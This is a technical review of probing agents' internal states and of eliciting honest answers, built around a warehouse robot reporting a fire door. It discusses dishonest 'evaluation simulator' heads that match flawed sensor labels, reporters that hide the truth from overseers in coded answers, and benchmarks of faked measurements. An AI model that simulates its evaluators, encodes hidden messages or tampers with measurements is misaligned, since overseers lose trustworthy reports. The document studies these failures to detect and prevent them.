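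Finding 500 open doors takes 417 hours of viewing. A readout that needs only 20 open doors requires about 17 hours of viewing, so the overseer has time for many more new questions.

The limit on the decoder's size matters because a large enough decoder can compute the answers itself instead of reading them from the robot's internal state. Whitney and colleagues compare this to an encrypted message that contains the enemy's plan, which takes an enormous amount of computation to extract. By a measure that ignores computation, the raw camera footage would always look at least as good as the robot's internal state.

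### Running the test on the robot

The designers should first train a readout that gets the question and a blank internal state. Without this baseline, a high score may show only that the answers hardly vary. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) reports high accuracy throughout a network that controls a robot arm, but nearly all the objects stood in the same places in every task, which made the answers easy to learn. The stove stayed off in all the data, so the researchers had to drop the question of whether it was on.

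Plain accuracy is no use for the door either, since "shut" is right 99% of the time. Allchin measures how much of the remaining gap a readout closes:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{majority}}{1-\text{majority}}$$

Here "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A door readout with 99.5% accuracy has a recovery of only 0.5.

Another baseline is a readout trained directly on the camera images. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained linear readouts on two world models of the Atari game Breakout. These readouts recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly, but so did a linear readout of the raw pixels, so the score can't be used to judge what the models had learned. The ball's horizontal position was a better test, because the models' readouts explained 85% and 81% of its variation, while the raw-pixel readout did worse than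 a constant guess.

Next, the designers should vary the size of the readout. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent trained on reward alone to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, a linear readout predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The smallest readout had 160 weights and used only the agent's state at that square. In the agent's middle layer, its F1 score, which penalises both missed pushes and false reports, was between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. The same readout on the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

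Making the readouts nine times larger added at most about 0.02 to the scores from the agent's state, while the scores from the raw board rose to about 0.4. So the agent had already computed most of what the answers required, and the readout only had to extract it. If the door readout instead improves a lot with size, the fact may be stored in a form that is hard to extract, or the readout may be inferring it from evidence that the robot never combined. Training the same large readout on the recorded camera images helps to tell these cases apart. If it does just as well there, its success is no evidence that the robot had worked out the fact.

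In Allchin's experiments with hidden machines, the size of the readout hardly mattered. Replacing the linear readout with a small neural network recovered the state in only 3 of the 106 cases where the linear readout had failed. This agrees with the result for the plain agent in the room of objects, and in Allchin's experiments the larger readout did have more weights.

To measure how many labels each readout needs, the designers can train it on 10, 30, 100 and 300 open doors and plot the errors. They should hold out whole shifts rather than random moments, because two images a second apart are almost identical. They should also hold out particular doors and situations. If doors mostly stick when the robot carries a heavy load, the readout may detect the load instead, and test shifts with the same pattern won't reveal this.

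*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a good test of this kind. In a robot arm's network, a readout for contact with an object kept working when the researchers made contact happen at unusual times. A readout for the phase of the task was less reliable, and often gave the wrong phase after they froze the arm for several actions. The equivalent test for the fire door would be to open it by hand when the robot is far from its usual route, provided the door is still in a camera's view.

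The last step is to train a control robot with the same data and settings but no door target. If answers can be read out of the control robot just as easily, the target was unnecessary. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) makes this sort of comparison for a world model of a simple game, and reports that facts about the game were easier to decode when the model was trained with a loss on linear readouts than without it. The designers should also run the comparison on the sprinkler question, since an improvement there would mean that the door target helps with questions nobody trained for. They need to train each robot several times, or they may mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the target.

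### What later studies change

In Sokoban, a box pushed into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the reward depends heavily on where boxes will go. This may explain why facts about the future could be read out of an agent trained on reward alone, which seems to contradict the experiment with the room of objects. The Sokoban result gives no reason to expect an agent to foresee effects that don't affect its reward.

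Bush and colleagues also tried to read out which action the agent would take a given number of steps ahead. Even with 10,240 weights, these readouts were only slightly better than ones that used the raw board. The agent apparently stored its plan by square rather than by time. An overseer who had asked only about timing might have concluded that the agent had no plan, so designers should try several forms of a question before they conclude that the agent lacks the information.

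Results from newer world models suggest that simple facts can be read out of an agent that doesn't generate images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three designs, two of which never reconstruct their observations, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. In most conditions, readouts recovered positions with 0% to 7% of the error obtained with shuffled labels. Velocities were harder to recover, with errors of 3% to 22% on the same measure. *LeWorldModel* (2026) similarly reports that physical quantities can be decoded from a model that doesn't reconstruct pixels, though all the methods it compared had difficulty with the orientation of a block.

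These tasks have only a few moving parts, and a contrastive loss might do better on them than in a room with 50 kinds of object. So the newer results weaken the case for generating pixels, but they don't show that any predictive loss would capture a small detail such as an open door.

A world model can also forecast poorly even when facts about the present can be read from it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had each world model predict its own future internal states from a known series of actions, then compared these with the states it computed from what actually happened. Some agents earned high rewards even though the predicted and computed states diverged after a few steps. With camera input, predictions for the cart and pole became inaccurate within 0.6 seconds. To predict whether the door will be open at the end of the shift, a designer therefore shouldn't run the robot's world model forward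 for hours and apply a readout to the result. A general value function trained on that outcome avoids the long chain of predictions.

A robot that performs better does not necessarily have a more readable state. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working versions of a model that plans how to push a block. Their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%, but linear readouts explained 89% or 90% of the variation in the physical state for all four.

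Later training can make facts harder to read. Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, compared a model that handles images and text with a version further trained to control a robot. They trained identical decoders on all 36 layers of both models to estimate the distance from the camera to each point in an image. The robot version did worse at every layer. At the last layer, the share of points with a roughly correct distance fell from 75% to 51%. Removing part of the computation in the robot version's last three layers raised it to 58%, so some of the information was still there, and those layers made it harder to read.

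That result comes from one pair of models on one set of tasks, but it is a warning for designers who rely on pretraining. A language model may start out with a readable record of its surroundings and lose some of it while it learns to deliver parcels. Continued pretraining can also have this effect. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a model that learned from recordings of goal-directed behaviour. Linear readouts could identify its unlabelled subgoals about half the time, but they got worse when the model trained for more than 100,000 steps. The designers should therefore repeat the readout test after each stage of training.

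### Decoders that accept any question

*Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a much more powerful version of the question-answering decoder for agents built on language models. The decoder is itself a language model, trained to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's internal states. It is meant to handle questions very different from those it was trained on, so an overseer could ask about the sprinkler without collecting any sprinkler labels.

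Such an oracle isn't cheap to build under the definition above. It is typically a copy of the model under inspection with a small set of additional weights, so it is about as large as the agent itself. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a training set of about one million constructed examples. Once the oracle is trained, each new question takes almost no additional effort, so building one could be worthwhile for an overseer with many questions.

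The size of the oracle makes the blank-state baseline even more important. A model with general knowledge of warehouses can predict that a fire door is probably shut without reading anything from the robot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, warns that good answers alone don't show that a decoder of this kind has used the internal state.

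A wrong answer is hard to interpret too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that oracles can fail to report particular concepts even when the internal state contains them. If an oracle answers "shut" when the door is open, the designers should try a small readout trained on door labels before they conclude that the robot has no record of the door being open.

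## Testing whether the answers are honest or only match the labels

A door head can pass every readout test and still be systematically wrong, because those tests score it against labels. If the labels are wrong in some recognisable situation, a head that reproduces the error scores better than one that reports the door's state correctly.

Suppose the designers record 1,000 episodes, chosen so that the door is open in about half of them, and take the labels from the contact sensor on the door frame. In 20 episodes, a pallet leans against the frame and holds the sensor's switch closed, so the label is "shut" even though the door is open. The pallet is always in the same place, and the robot's rear camera shows both the pallet and the open door.

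The robot's own model makes "open" the most probable answer in those 20 episodes, so an honest head matches only 980 of the 1,000 labels. An evaluation simulator predicts the labels and matches them all. If each head always assigns 99% probability to its answer, the average logarithmic loss is 0.102 for the honest head and 0.010 for the simulator. About 90% of the honest head's loss comes from the 20 episodes in which it is right and the label is wrong, so training pushes it strongly towards simulation.

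Designers who find the 20 episodes can delete them or correct their labels. The table shows how many labels each kind of head would match. The last column is for a head that predicts what the designers will write down after they check the sensor.

| Training data | Honest head | Simulator of the sensor | Simulator of the sensor plus checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 episodes, sensor labels | 980 | 1,000 | 980 |
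| The 980 episodes without the pallet | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| All 1,000 episodes, 20 labels corrected | 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 |

After deletion, the data no longer distinguish between the three heads. Correction rules out the head that simulates the sensor, but one that predicts the designers' conclusions still fits perfectly. That head will be wrong whenever the designers would be, for example about a door that rests against its frame without latching.

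### What the impossibility theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues analyse cases like this with *causal influence diagrams*. These are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. They contain chance variables for facts about the world, decisions for what the agent does, and a utility for the score that training maximises. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. For the robot, the main arrows are

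$$Y\to\text{camera}\to D\to U,\qquad Y\to E\to U$$

where $Y$ is the door, $D$ is the robot's answer, $E$ is the sensor's reading and $U$ is the score, which is 1 if $D=E$ and 0 otherwise. The pallet has arrows to both the camera and the sensor. There is no direct arrow from the door to the score, because the designers can't score an answer against something they don't observe.

An answer is *truthful* if it matches the actual value of $Y$, whatever the agent believes. An honest answer can be false for two reasons, which Friedl and colleagues illustrate with football referees. One referee rightly trusts linesmen who are correct 99% of the time, so he occasionally makes an honest call that is false. Another is also honest but has a bad model of the world. He wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules their correct calls.

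Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which neither thing happens. If the agent's observations always determine the value of $Y$, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct. The honest policies are then exactly the truthful ones, so rewarding true answers would reward honest ones. The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet two further conditions: the best answers must depend on how the facts in the world are distributed, and the answer must not affect the score by changing the world. The warehouse would violate the last condition if the answer "open" sent a porter to shut the door before the sensor took its reading. The theorem also doesn't cover a robot whose camera sometimes misses the door, because its observations don't always determine $Y$.

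Theorem 5.1 applies to the first row of the table. The evaluator, here the sensor, makes *learnable mistakes* if for some observations the most probable label differs from the most probable truth:

$$\arg\max_y\Pr(E=y\mid\mathrm{pa}^D)\ \neq\ \arg\max_y\Pr(Y=y\mid\mathrm{pa}^D)$$

With an open door and a pallet in view, the left side is "shut" and the right side is "open". Under the same two conditions on the environment, every robustly capable agent is then a dishonest evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means the agent earns the highest possible expected score under every distribution in question. Real networks don't reach that standard, and a head that hasn't yet learned what the pallet does to the sensor may keep giving honest answers, but more training would then make it less honest.

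Random errors do less harm. If the sensor misread 20 episodes without any visible sign, the best prediction of the label would still be the true state of the door, so honest heads and simulators would give the same answers. The same holds by this definition if the pallet fools the sensor only 40% of the time, because "open" is still the likelier label. Friedl and colleagues consider agents that assert a single value, however. A head that outputs probabilities would learn to assign "open" a probability of only 60% whenever it sees the pallet, even if the camera clearly shows that the door is open.

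Theorem 5.2 applies to the second row, where every label is correct. The proof compares two goals, saying what is true and saying what the evaluator will say. The same policies are best for both goals on the training data, but the goals require different answers in any situation outside that data where the evaluator makes mistakes. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may therefore produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues had already made the arguments behind Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 informally.

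This proof depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Under the theorem, developers using such a strategy can't be certain of getting the honest agent. The theorem gives no probability, so it holds whether training produces a simulator half the time or once in a million runs.

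### What the door target changes

Training on the door target pushes the trunk to track the door, which makes an honest answer possible. But the sensor's reading also depends on the pallet. If the trunk tracks both, the head can use that information to predict the sensor's mistakes, and the loss rewards the head for doing so.

The trunk can get a perfect score while storing even less information. The sensor reads "open" only if the door is open and no pallet holds the switch closed. If the trunk stored only whether both conditions were met, the head could match all 1,000 labels. But with a pallet against the frame, the internal state would be the same whether the door was open or shut. The door's position would again be missing, this time only in the episodes where the sensor is wrong, and no readout could recover it.

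Adding a target that depends on the door in a different way makes this less likely. For example, if the robot also has to predict the draught in the corridor, it needs to distinguish open doors from shut ones even when the doors are behind pallets.

### Questions that someone can check

Anyone can find out whether a fire door is open by walking over to it, so the designers can check a random sample of episodes, including ones in which the sensor seems to work. If a fault affects 2% of episodes, 149 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one affected episode. For a fault that affects one episode in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 checks to have the same chance.

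They can find more by staging faults that never occurred in training. For instance, they could open the door and tape down the switch in view of the camera. A head that now answers "shut" is simulating the sensor. A head that answers "open" may be honest, but it may also be simulating the sensor and wrongly predicting how the tape affects the switch. The designers should therefore first check that the robot can predict the sensor's reading under the staged fault when asked for it explicitly.

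For some questions, nobody can supply a reliable label. The overseer may want to know whether a particular door would have been shut if the robot had stayed parked, and no inspection of that episode can settle it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that judges whether code is correct. An engineer labels training snippets that are all simple enough to judge reliably, but the users also want answers about code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to detect. More labels from the same engineer wouldn't help with that code. The agent has to generalise from questions with reliable labels to questions without them, and by Theorem 5.2, good performance on the first group doesn't guarantee honesty on the second.

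### Two heads that share a world model

In 2021, Christiano suggested training an honest head and a simulator together. He worried that the simulator is easier to learn, since the world model already covers how people answer questions, while the honest head needs extra rules for translating the world model into human language. In his illustration, the world model takes a trillion bits to describe, the simulator takes another 1,000 and the honest head another 10,000. A learning process biased toward short descriptions would therefore produce the simulator.

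Christiano's proposal makes the honest head help to describe the world model:

1. The learning process chooses both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This costs $N/2+11{,}000$ bits.
2. It fills in the other half, but accepts only world models in which the two heads agree on the training questions. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ of the possible models of people uses language correctly, this requirement saves 10,000 bits, and the stage costs $N/2-10{,}000$.

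The total is $N+1{,}000$ bits, the same as for the simulator alone, so the honest head is no longer at a disadvantage but has no advantage either. To give it an advantage, Christiano would add examples in which careful checks have corrected the ordinary labels, as in the last row of the table. A simulator of the careful checks would still fit these examples, so he needs it to be harder to describe than a simulator of the ordinary labels. He called his assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and doubted that the specifics would hold up.

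Requiring the heads to agree also saves fewer bits for a fire door than for a whole language. Agreement on a wide range of questions rules out nearly all models of how people talk, but a contact sensor takes few bits to describe, so there are few to save. Christiano noted that training could make the heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other. The proposal is still an argument about description lengths, and it would need an efficient way to search for world models in which the heads agree.

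### Forcing predictions through the answers

Another proposal forces the network to rely on its own answers, so that false ones make its predictions worse. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar won one of 32 prizes for it in a contest that drew 197 proposals, according to *ELK prize results* by the Alignment Research Center, which also published the report by Christiano and colleagues. They split the network into a reporter, which sees the observations and answers questions in ordinary language, and a predictor, which can question the reporter and has to predict what the camera will show next.

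Suppose that in each of the 20 pallet episodes, the robot later drives back past the door and its camera shows the door open. The predictor can get all 20 images right if the reporter's answer is "open", but it gets all 20 wrong if the answer is "shut" and it relies on that answer. Training the whole system on prediction error would then favour the honest reporter.

But the reporter can pass on the truth in code. It could say "It is shut" when the door really is shut, and "The door is shut" when the door is open behind a pallet. The overseer would take both sentences to mean the same thing, while the predictor could learn to tell them apart. The Alignment Research Center considers codes like this nearly always available, and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that this objection defeats.

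Designers can restrict the reporter to yes-or-no answers and require the answers to be consistent with one another. The reporter can still hide information in its answers to questions that the observations don't settle. Ten independent questions of this kind can carry 10 bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 situations, and the state of the door takes only one bit. The centre's simple example is a question about the dark side of the moon. Designers can exclude such irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is plausible, many relevant facts are uncertain too, including whether any tampering took place. It isn't clear that a network could learn such a code efficiently. The centre treats the claim that it could as an additional pessimistic assumption, and it awarded prizes to proposals that failed only under that assumption.

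In Lin and colleagues' design, a robot computes its action values from named predictions, and the reward signal doesn't reach those predictions. This avoids direct pressure towards such a code. The bottleneck can't use the same protection, because the reporter is penalized for false answers only if the prediction error reaches it, and that error signal can also train it to use a code.

### Training methods that prefer honest heads

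Theorem 5.2 doesn't apply to a training method that favours honest agents over equally capable simulators. Friedl and colleagues give a minimum skill requirement as an example of a strategy that isn't indifferent between a capable agent and an incapable one, but this wouldn't favour honesty, because an honest head and a simulator would both meet the requirement.

When several rules fit the data equally well, ordinary training is more likely to find some than others, a tendency called its inductive bias. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) describes the case where an unintended rule agrees with the intended one on every training example. If the inductive bias doesn't favor the intended rule, training may find the unintended one, which fails when conditions change.

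For a small network trained from scratch on the 980 episodes, the bias towards simpler rules probably favours honesty. "The door is open" is a simpler rule than "the door is open and no pallet holds the switch", and the network cannot learn the second part from these episodes. An agent built on a language model may already have learned a lot about faulty sensors and how people label data, so Christiano's argument that simulation is simpler applies more strongly to it.

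A more active approach, described in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), learns a small set of different functions that all fit the labelled data, then uses a little extra information to choose among them. It also uses unlabelled examples from the new conditions, where the functions can give different answers. The tests included image collections altered so that, for instance, every waterbird in the labelled data appeared against water. For the robot, the designers would train several door heads on the 980 episodes, run them on unlabelled episodes with pallets, and send someone to check the doors on which the heads disagree. A few visits might be enough to rule out the head that simulates the sensor. The method doesn't help when nobody can find out which head is right.

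Many of the contest entries tried to favour honesty by looking inside the network, which also avoids indifference. One entry would penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only a little. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the vault's camera, faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames. An honest reporter's answers would barely change from one attempt to the next, while a simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe" as soon as the camera missed the screen going up. The Alignment Research Center objects that a small change inside a network can represent a large change in the world. If the network stores facts as sentences, for instance, adding the word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning.

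Other entries would penalise reporters that use many parts of the predictor's internal state. This backfires if working out what a person will believe takes fewer parts than working out what is true. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible world in which it fails, however unlikely, so their objections don't show how often such methods would fail on real networks.

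### Experiments with measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests several methods on language models. Each example in its four datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome, and a hidden true value. In the *trusted* examples, the measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted* examples include *fake positives*, in which every measurement is positive although the outcome didn't occur. The methods may use the texts and measurements, but not the true values for untrusted examples.

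In the simplest dataset, short Python programs try to steal or protect a diamond in a vault. The measurements check the vault's hardness, its shine and its printed description. A program can fake all three by leaving a hard rock in the vault and replacing the functions that report the other two properties. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives and 40% are real successes.

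The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of fake positives. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For comparison, they trained detectors on the true values. The table gives the AUROC for the original models' predictions of individual measurements.

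| Dataset | Question | Fake positives in training data | AUROC for predicting measurements | Detectors trained without true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault? | 8% | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | 13% | 0.92 | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
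| Text properties | Does the text meet a certain condition? | 2% | 0.84 | The best method beat the baselines but not by enough to approach the comparison detector |
| Function correctness | Is the program correct? | 4.5% | 0.77 | No method clearly improved on the baselines |

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the diamond data. They write in their results section that no method came close to a detector trained on the true values, but in their discussion they write that some nearly matched it. On the generated stories, some probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate faked profits above real ones, even though every label in their training set was correct.

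The best method on most of the datasets was to look for evidence of tampering. Applied to the fire door, with a contact sensor, a draught sensor and a corridor camera, it would work like this:

1. Train the robot to predict all three measurements.
2. Collect trusted episodes, in which someone has confirmed that the measurements are right, and untrusted episodes in which the measurements contradict each other.
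3. Train a linear probe on the robot's internal state to distinguish the two groups.
4. Apply the probe to untrusted episodes in which all three measurements say "shut".

The hope is that episodes where all the measurements are wrong look similar inside the network to episodes where only some are. If a pallet causes a false reading on the contact sensor but not on the other two, the disagreement provides a training example without anyone inspecting the door. The accompanying post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, explains that one yes-or-no sensor can't provide this kind of evidence, but a single video camera may, because a faked video can look wrong in many ways.

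According to the post, the approach will probably work only for concrete outcomes that people understand and can measure soon afterwards, perhaps within a week. That includes a fire door left open but not a hinge that fails next month. The post describes the method as useful but not robust. Two of the datasets, text properties and function correctness, lack failed attempts that leave strong evidence of tampering, so their poor results may not carry over to realistic cases. However, all the datasets were fixed in advance, so no agent learned to evade the detectors, and agents that interfere with sensors on purpose may be harder to catch.

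Roger and some of his colleagues later compared this problem with *weak-to-strong generalisation*, training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor. They consider tampering the easier special case, because the measurements would be sufficient if nothing interfered with them. But they had not found a definition precise enough to tell whether a dataset has the structure their methods need. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues still listed benchmarks of this kind as future work, along with tests on models with deliberately hidden knowledge.

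## Measuring the cost in capability

A robot that answers honestly about fire doors may deliver fewer parcels on time. Warehouse operators might accept a small drop in on-time deliveries in exchange for reliable answers, but they need to know how large the drop would be.

The finished robot can be worse at its job because the network's trunk has a fixed size, so capacity used to track doors isn't available for tracking parcels. Training signals from door errors and late parcels may also push the same weights in opposite directions.

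Apart from any loss of capability, training an agent to predict these targets takes money and time because it requires computation and labels and slows development. A small output head for the door adds almost no computation, but targets written in text can add a lot. Labels require sensors, simulators or people. Development slows down because designers must tune a loss weight for every new target. If they try three learning rates with three random seeds each, they train nine robots. Trying five weights as well brings the total to 45.

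### When two gradients conflict

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, measure conflict between gradients, such as the task gradient $g_t$ and the door gradient $g_d$, by the cosine of the angle between them, which is negative when they conflict:

$$\cos\varphi=\frac{g_t\cdot g_d}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_d\rVert}$$

Suppose the trunk has only two weights, with $g_t=(2,0)$ and $g_d=(-1,1)$. The cosine is $-2/(2\sqrt2)\approx-0.71$. Training moves weights against the gradient, so lowering the first weight improves deliveries but worsens the door predictions. The second weight affects only the door predictions.

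If a small training step subtracts a multiple of some vector $u$ from the weights, the task loss falls in proportion to $g_t\cdot u$ and the door loss in proportion to $g_d\cdot u$. The table compares three ways to choose $u$.

| Update | $u$ | Fall in task loss | Fall in door loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two gradients | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Drop the door gradient when it conflicts | (2, 0) | 4 | −2 |
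| Remove the conflicting part of each gradient, then add | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

With plain addition, deliveries improve half as fast as they would without the door target, and the door predictions don't improve at all.

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, proposed dropping the extra loss's gradient whenever its cosine similarity with the main loss's gradient is negative. Two losses can agree at one point in training and conflict at another. In the paper's simplest example, the main loss is $(\theta-10)^2$ and the extra loss is $\theta^2$. Raising $\theta$ reduces both losses at $\theta=-20$, but at $\theta=5$ it reduces the main loss and increases the extra one. Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, training under their rule still reaches a local minimum of the main loss, though possibly more slowly than without the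 extra loss.

They tested the rule on agents in small grid worlds. Each agent could imitate a teacher, but the teacher had learned in a version of the world with an additional reward that no longer existed, so its advice was only partly useful. After 10,000 training steps, agents that learned from reward alone and agents that always added the imitation loss both scored slightly above 1 point, while agents that used the rule averaged 3. When the teacher was perfect, though, the rule did worse than always adding the imitation loss, because noisy estimates of the cosine made the agents ignore some good advice.

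The rule suits designers who care only about the main task, which is the case Du and colleagues had in mind. It is a bad fit for the fire door, because it stops training the door predictions exactly when training them would hurt the main task. It could also waste labels when the two gradients are unrelated, because noise will make the estimated cosine negative on roughly half the steps, and the rule will discard about half of the door's training signal.

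Yu and colleagues treat both tasks as important. Their method, PCGrad, leaves gradients alone when they agree. When they conflict, it subtracts from each one the part that points against the other:

$$g_t\leftarrow g_t-\frac{g_t\cdot g_d}{\lVert g_d\rVert^2}\,g_d$$

and likewise for $g_d$, using the original $g_t$. In the example, $g_t$ becomes $(1,1)$ and $g_d$ becomes $(0,1)$, which gives the sum $(1,2)$ in the table.

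The sum of two conflicting gradients is still the right direction for reducing the combined loss, so conflict isn't harmful in itself. Yu and colleagues argue that it does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then follows the larger gradient, but it helps that gradient's task less and hurts the other task more than expected from the slopes.

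An agent trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and about 70% of the tasks in a set of 50. Standard agents learned less than half of the tasks in either set. Training a separate agent for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

### Whether the remedies help

Later tests suggest that designers can get the same benefit by tuning the loss weights. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained networks to translate English into two other languages. They varied the share of training data from each language, which on average has the same effect as changing the loss weights. This produced a curve of the best available trade-offs, where improving one translation meant making the other worse.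 In training, PCGrad and the other specialised methods reached only trade-offs that a fixed mix of data could also reach. When one language was Romanian, which had far less data, a well-chosen fixed mix did better than all of them on new text.

The two-weight example shows why this is plausible. PCGrad's update $(1,2)$ equals $1.5\,g_t+2\,g_d$, which is the same as adding the gradients with a weight of 4/3 on the door and taking a step 1.5 times as long. PCGrad's weights can change at every step, but Xin and colleagues found that they hardly did in most of their runs.

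Calculating a separate gradient for each task also slowed training in the translation experiments, from about 12 steps per second to about 5. A network four times as deep, trained in the ordinary way, ran at about that slower speed, and the larger networks improved both translations. If a door target makes the robot late, a bigger trunk is probably a better use of computing time than a more complicated training method.

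Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler method. They added the losses with equal weights and used standard techniques against overfitting and instability. This matched or beat the specialised methods in supervised and reinforcement learning. They suspect that plain addition looked weak in earlier comparisons because results varied between runs or because researchers did too little to prevent overfitting.

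There are theoretical reasons to be cautious about PCGrad too. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), PCGrad has no clear objective that each step improves, and in practice it relies on projecting the gradients in random order.

These results don't show that adding a door target would reduce capability only slightly. Xin and colleagues studied supervised learning, and Kurin and colleagues, in their reinforcement learning experiments, trained agents on several tasks, not on one task with extra predictions. But a sweep of the loss weight is a sensible first attempt, and the designers need one anyway to measure how much capability the agent loses.

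### What happened with false targets and random rewards

An extra training target can also seem to improve an agent for reasons unrelated to what the target teaches. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, from September 2026, tests this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters. The model trained on 20,000 recorded steps from ALFWorld, the set of text-based household tasks. As in the earlier work on reinforcement world model learning, it wrote eight predictions of the environment's reply to each recorded action and received no reward for completing tasks.

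The researchers trained three versions with the same data and settings:

- With *true targets*, a prediction earned a reward if its meaning was close enough to the actual reply.
- With *mismatched targets*, the researchers scored the prediction against a real reply from a different step.
- With *coin-flip rewards*, each prediction earned 1 or 0 at random, whatever it contained.

They then measured how often each version completed household tasks, with and without a list of the available actions in the prompt. A separate language model judged the accuracy of the predictions on steps that weren't in the training data.

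| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Success in one attempt, with list (%) | Success within 64 attempts, with list (%) | Success in one attempt, no list (%) | Success within 64 attempts, no list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| True targets | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

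Training the agent to predict the world tripled its success rate with the list (first two rows), but most of that gain did not require correct targets. Mismatched targets produced 89% of it while making the predictions much worse, and coin flips produced 73%. True targets beat mismatched ones by 2.75 percentage points, and even that small difference is uncertain because the published confidence intervals cover variation between tasks but not between training runs.

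Without the list, true targets did worst of the three. Their use gave a single-attempt success rate 9 points higher than the untrained model's but more than 5 points lower than with coin flips, so they appear to help or hurt depending on the baseline.

Training changed the behaviour of all three versions in similar ways. With the list, the untrained model failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps and repeated itself on 25%. After training, those rates fell to 14–20% and 2–3%. The trained versions also compared alternative actions more often. Much of the gain therefore probably came from acting more competently in general, which the model could do without learning anything new about the environment.

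True targets may have helped. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the eight predictions, so that each prediction could receive another's score, success with the list fell from 37.3% to 28.4%. But shuffling also lowered success with mismatched targets, from 34.6% to 31.7%, so consistent feedback apparently helped even when it was about the wrong reply.

These results weaken the earlier evidence that most of the gain from this method came from correct predictions. That evidence came from a control run that rewarded any well-formed output and did much worse. This kind of training compares predictions within a group of eight, so when all eight are well formed, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Rewards assigned by coin flip nearly always vary within a group, so they keep changing the model. The earlier control may have done badly simply because it involved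 much less training.

The pattern also appeared in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. True targets raised prediction accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7%, and mismatched targets lowered it to 10.1%, yet single-attempt success stayed below 2% in every version. On VisualWebArena, where agents use websites through screenshots, coin-flip training raised success within 64 attempts from 34.8% to 39.8%. The researchers didn't train a version with true targets there, partly because that required another model to turn the screenshots into text.

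Some evidence points the other way. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* cites a 2025 study of Rubik's cubes by Gupta and colleagues. They found that training a model to predict the cube's state made that state easier to read out, and that models with more readable states gained more from later reinforcement learning. The state of a cube determines which moves solve it, so knowing it correctly may matter more than knowing a typical reply in ALFWorld.

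More parcels on time wouldn't show that the warehouse robot had learned about the door, or that it used its door predictions. Better predictions need a control as well, because in ALFWorld, coin flips alone accounted for 7 of the 11 points that true targets added to prediction accuracy. The model with mismatched targets completed tasks about as well as the one with true targets but was wrong about most replies, so good task performance is poor evidence that an agent's answers are correct.

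### Targets chosen for the agent's own decisions

Designers who only want better performance can choose targets for that purpose. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, from June 2026, introduces Agent-Authored World Modeling, which works like this:

1. Before acting, the agent writes down three things it believes about how the environment works and three questions whose answers would affect its next action.
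2. A search finds recorded steps that bear on each belief and question.
3. Another language model reads this evidence, corrects the beliefs, answers the questions where it can, and writes a short paragraph about the environment.
4. The agent trains to produce that paragraph from its current situation.

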